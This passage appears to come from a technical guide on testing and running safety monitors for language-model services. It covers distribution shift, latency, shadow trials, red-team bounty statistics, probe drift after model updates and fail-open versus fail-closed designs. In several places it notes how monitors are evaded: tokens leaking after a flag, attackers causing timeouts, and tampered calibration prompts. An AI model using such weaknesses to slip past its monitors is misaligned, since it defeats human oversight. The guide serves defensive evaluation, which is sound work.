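A good score on held-out data does not show that a monitor will work on new kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes did very well when the training and test examples came from the same public dataset, but missed most attacks in long prompts. Choosing between training runs by validation error also helped little. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, and the version with the lowest validation error typically had a weighted test error only 0.3 percentage points below that of the median version, while the best design beat a plain linear probe by 3.9 points.

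The next test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as longer prompts, more turns or a different product. Each kind of shift needs its own score. In the Gemini tests, an early design from the AlphaEvolve search flagged 1.6% of harmless multi-turn security conversations but missed 42% of attacks that used published jailbreaks. A linear probe with a moving average missed 3% of those attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations.

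Some of these tests need no new labels. For example, adding a harmless, irrelevant document to an exchange should not change the monitor's verdict, so an operator can add one and count how many verdicts change. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models this way and found that even one such document changed some of their verdicts. Operators should run this test before launching any product that looks up documents for the model. However, tests on shifted data cover only the changes that somebody anticipated.

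### Timing under load

A load test replays realistic traffic at normal and peak rates, including some very long prompts, and records how long each verdict takes. It does not show whether the verdicts are right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that its guard model had a median latency of 19 to 25 milliseconds and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second.

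Suppose the output monitor in the invented service checks escalated replies every ten tokens. If 5.5% of the 116 replies in progress were escalated, the monitor would run about 32 checks a second. If traffic tripled, it would run about 96, so a test that stopped at 50 checks a second would not show how the monitor performs at peak load.

The slowest checks matter more than the median check. A 500-token reply needs 50 checks, and if each check independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the time limit, about 40% of these replies will have at least one late check. To keep this to one reply in 1,000, the operator needs a limit that only one check in 50,000 exceeds.

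The test should also confirm that a flag stops the reply. In the original 2025 study, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues received a report of what seemed to be a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The cause was a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply, which is about 2.6 seconds of text in the invented service. Testers can catch such errors by counting the tokens that arrive after a flag in the same software that will serve the public.

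### A trial on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the monitor scores live traffic but the service does not act on its output. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

A trial like this measures the flag rate, the escalation rate and the computing overhead on the real mix of users. At the same flag rate, the hypothetical service would collect 15,500 flags in 31 days, enough that chance would hardly affect the measured rate. Reviewers can also read how each flagged reply ended, which they cannot do once the monitor starts stopping replies. If about 18% of flags are correct, labelling 400 randomly chosen flags would measure that share to within about four percentage points.

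The trial gives little information about recall, because missed exchanges are too rare to find by sampling. It also doesn't show how people respond to refusals, because the new monitor doesn't issue any during the trial. An older monitor should stay on for protection, but it will cut off some replies before the new one can process them. The results may also depend on the season, because the probe tends to flag scientific requests, and students and laboratories probably ask fewer questions in late December than during term.

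### One system with two refusal rates

Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reports for the first-generation system. Cunningham and colleagues report a first-generation rate of 0.073% in their own comparison, which would make the drop about a third. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but the two first-generation rates come from different builds and measurements.

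| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Quantity | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model | Share of queries the system refused |
| Traffic | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | First week of production use |
| Policy | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
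| Limit when setting thresholds | On WildChat, 0.5% extra refusals over several turns and 5% refusals on single turns | 0.1% refusals on WildChat |

The stricter limit probably explains most of the gap. The unit of measurement may also contribute, because a conversation can contain several queries and counts as refused if any one of them is. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 0.38% of 5,000 is 19 conversations and 0.073% would be about four. The difference in policy should have had the opposite effect, because Sharma and colleagues' improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when they applied it to the broader set of weapons.

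The 87% figure therefore reflects changes in both the monitor and the measurement. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, including any that were rightly refused.

### Red-teaming

Unlike a fixed dataset, red-teamers change their methods when an attempt to defeat the monitor fails. Cunningham and colleagues counted only high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that worked on more than five of their eight test questions.

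The intervals in the table treat the number of vulnerabilities as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. For the production system, the limits are averages of 0.025 and 5.57 vulnerabilities per campaign. The lower average would produce one or more vulnerabilities only 2.5% of the time, and the higher would produce one or none equally rarely. Dividing the limits by 198,000 queries gives the interval for the rate.

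| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The intervals overlap. The average rate across all four campaigns, 1.2 per 100,000, lies inside every one of them.

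Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the first and last systems is useful. Participants found 14 vulnerabilities in the two together, and the production system received 22% of the queries. If the two were equally hard to break, the production system would have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The results favour the newer system but do not establish that it is more secure. Because participants found one vulnerability in the production system, the campaign would have needed about 474,000 queries to support a claim of fewer than one per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

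Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The production campaign averaged about 114 queries an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours, so many queries were probably small variations on the same idea rather than independent attempts.

The campaigns also differed in ways that affect the comparison:

- The first generation guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect the choice between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 to matter little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.
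- For the last two systems, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. They also gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may have improved more than the rates suggest.
- The query totals include only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter monitor brings more people over that line, which adds queries to the total and can lower the rate without preventing a single attack.

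A red-teaming result applies only to the configuration the attackers faced. Sharma and colleagues' prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They tested the version with the 0.38% figure against automated attacks instead. An operator that loosens a threshold after red-teaming should therefore repeat at least part of the campaign.

Skilled attackers have still got past monitors of this kind, including one that held up well in its bounty programme.

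### Checks in service

After launch, the operator needs continuous checks and a rule for when to act on them. The trigger for model updates comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). The other triggers are starting points to adjust to the normal variation in each service.

| Failure | How it shows | Check | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
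| Traffic drifts | Flags or escalations change for one product, language or policy | Daily rates for each group, and known attacks sent through the live system | A rate doubles or halves, or the monitor misses an attack it used to catch |
| A model update invalidates the probe | Escalations jump or collapse after the release | Stored harmless and harmful prompts, scored on the new model before release | The share of harmless prompts over the threshold doubles or halves, or recall falls by ten points |
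| The monitor times out | Refusals jump, or exchanges continue without a verdict | Share of exchanges with a missing verdict | More than 0.1% in any five minutes |
| False flags swamp the reviewers | The queue grows and decisions become hasty | Age of the oldest case, and accuracy on cases with known answers | A case waits more than a day, or accuracy falls by ten points |

The overall flag rate is an unreliable way to detect drift that lowers recall. If the monitor in the hypothetical service raised 500 flags a day, 90 of them correct, and then began to miss every harmful exchange, it would still raise about 410. Ordinary variation between weekdays and weekends could hide that drop. The operator can detect the loss directly by running known attacks through the monitor, but only for attacks it already has.

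### Model updates

Duan tested frozen linear probes on two open-weight models after 12 kinds of update, for 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, layer, update and training run. He measured AUC, the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Monitors for private data were the most fragile. In a smaller check of 12 cases, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on replies, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

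AUC can miss a large rise in false positives. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of examples stays the same, and so does the AUC, but more harmless examples cross the threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and all rise by one standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless exchanges will flag about 9%, and one that used to flag 0.05% will flag 1.1%, or 22 times as many.

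Shire and Kim observed such failures in real model releases. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed when the model was updated. In 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by only 0.0058. In the comparison where the rate at least halved, recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. Most of these large shifts came when a base model became an instruction-following one. Only three came from the nine later-stage updates, which are closer to what a running service would install, although those tests also used a different prompt format.

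The check takes little compute because the operator only has to rescore its stored harmless prompts. Counting how many crossed the threshold identified 94% of the damaging updates across different layers and raised false alarms on 11% of the others. A check based on AUC identified 2% of the damaging updates. Thresholds with lower false positive rates require more prompts. At a rate of 0.05%, 2,000 prompts produce one flag on average, which is too few to reveal a doubling of the rate, whereas 20,000 produce ten. For a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic, 2,000 prompts are enough.

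Resetting the threshold on the new scores brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in nine comparisons. Resetting does not restore lost recall, and after the update with the largest rise, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before it. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering, because when ten high-scoring harmful prompts got into a set of 1,000, the reset monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

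Duan recommends another repair, a learned conversion of the new model's activations back into the old model's form. It restored enough AUC in all 111 cases that needed it, and he concluded that none required recalibrated scores. Shire and Kim's results suggest that a monitor with a strict threshold does need recalibration. After the conversion, the false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one fitting method and in 13 of the 27 with another. An operator should therefore reset the threshold after the conversion, and retrain the probe if recall on the stored harmful prompts remains low.

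### When the monitor gives no verdict

A service fails open if it lets an exchange continue when the monitor is unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks the exchange. Azure OpenAI fails open, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If its filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and still returns the usual success code. To detect the missed filtering, the customer's software has to check for an error message inside the response.

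*PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks prompts to coding agents for confidential data, fails closed. It blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than 10 seconds, returns an unreadable answer or cannot be reached. A 10-second limit would be too long to stop replies in the invented service, where a whole reply takes 10 seconds.

Suppose the invented service's output monitor times out on 1% of the 55,000 exchanges escalated each day. Failing closed, or refusing those exchanges, would add 550 refusals a day to the usual 500. Failing open, or allowing them, would let through about one more harmful exchange a day, or more if attackers learned to cause the timeouts.

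The choice can vary with the harm a policy is meant to prevent. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions when a check times out and letting lower-risk ones proceed with a log entry and a later review. It also proposes switching the whole system into a restricted mode after repeated timeouts. A cascade can also decide on the probe's score alone until the output monitor recovers. The operator should switch the monitor off in a test environment and confirm that the service follows the chosen rule.

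### When reviewers fall behind

Little published evidence shows how reviewers of language-model flags cope with overload, but the backlog is easy to estimate. Three reviewers who each spend six hours a day on flags, at two minutes a flag, can handle 540 a day, which is enough for the usual 500. If a model update doubles the flags to 1,000 a day, the backlog grows by 460 a day, and after a week a new flag waits about six days for review.

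If reviewers start upholding a smaller share of flags, the monitor may be raising more false alarms, or reviewers in a hurry may be dismissing flags without reading them properly. Mixing cases with known answers into the queue helps distinguish the two, because reviewers get these cases wrong if they are rushing, but not if the only problem is the monitor.

Once the review queue passes its limit, reviewers should take the highest-scoring cases first, plus a small random sample so that the operator can still estimate how many flags are correct. The operator should delay account suspensions that rest on unreviewed flags. Appeals provide further labels. Microsoft, for example, typically lets Azure OpenAI customers explain or fix a confirmed problem before it suspends them, except in severe or recurring cases. A successful explanation reveals a false alarm that the reviewers missed.
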